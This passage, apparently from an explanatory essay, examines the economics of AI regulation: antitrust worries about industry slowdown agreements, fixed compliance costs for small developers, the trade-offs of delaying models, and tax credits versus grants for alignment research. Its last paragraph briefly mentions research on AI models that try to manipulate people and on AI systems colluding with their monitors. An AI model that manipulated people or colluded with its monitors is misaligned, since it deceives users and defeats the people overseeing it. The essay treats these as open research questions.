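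The subscribers accept that any company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A law that slowed every company equally would cost subscribers about as much as a private agreement, but elected politicians would have decided on it, and voters could remove them. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said the companies needn't wait for one. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

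A private agreement can also omit the expensive part. Gan points out that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research or specify who should give it up.

### Objections to moving the bill

Critics of AI regulation say that its fixed costs favour large companies, a concern that also applies to the price of AI. Suppose a universal rule costs a large company 1 per unit of service and a small company 10, and the market price rises by 1. The large company passes on its whole cost to customers, but the small one must absorb 9 and may close, which would leave the large company with one fewer competitor. Critics accuse large companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they shape the industry's rules to suit themselves.

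One option is to vary the rules by the developer's size. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 did this, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said the bill covered only the handful of leading companies. This approach would spare most start-ups the cost, but it could miss a small company with a very dangerous model. A rule based on a model's abilities would cover that company but would also make it bear the cost. Governments could then pay for a small developer's tests, so that the model is still tested but at taxpayers' expense.

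Petti argues in Reason that a ban on uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding AI and from building defences against its misuse. Exemptions for small companies don't fully solve this problem. His argument is a good reason to give outside researchers access to models, and to be more careful with limits on research than with tests before release. It is a weaker objection to liability, which leaves people free to do the research as long as they pay for any damage.

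Delaying a model can also harm the public. Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and safety work delays it by three months. About 2,500 people would die who would otherwise have lived. Most of them would never have bought the model, so they are third parties, just as the victims of an accident would be. A company that rushes may be giving them a benefit it isn't paid for, so the externality argument alone can't establish that companies move too fast.

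Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes. If three more months of work lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 10,000 lives on average, and the delay would be worth it. A reduction of 0.01 points would save only 1,000, and the delay would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure probabilities that small for a disaster that has never happened. Regulators can reduce the conflict by delaying only the dangerous uses, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, or by capping the total delay, as in Gan's model.

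Public money can also pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Fox mentions tax credits as one way to support alignment research. If a company already spends $300 million a year on such research and a 20% credit persuades it to spend $330 million, the government pays $66 million for $30 million of extra research. The other $36 million goes to shareholders or to other company spending, which might include capability research.

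Grants for work that no company needs for its next product avoid much of this waste. The Alignment Project invites research on questions such as when a model that is trying to manipulate people would still reveal useful information. It also asks for research on how to stop AI systems from colluding with the systems that monitor them. The answers could matter a great deal for later models, but customers are unlikely to pay for them now. Fox adds that such research would be worth funding even if it failed, because governments would learn that they can't count on a technical solution.
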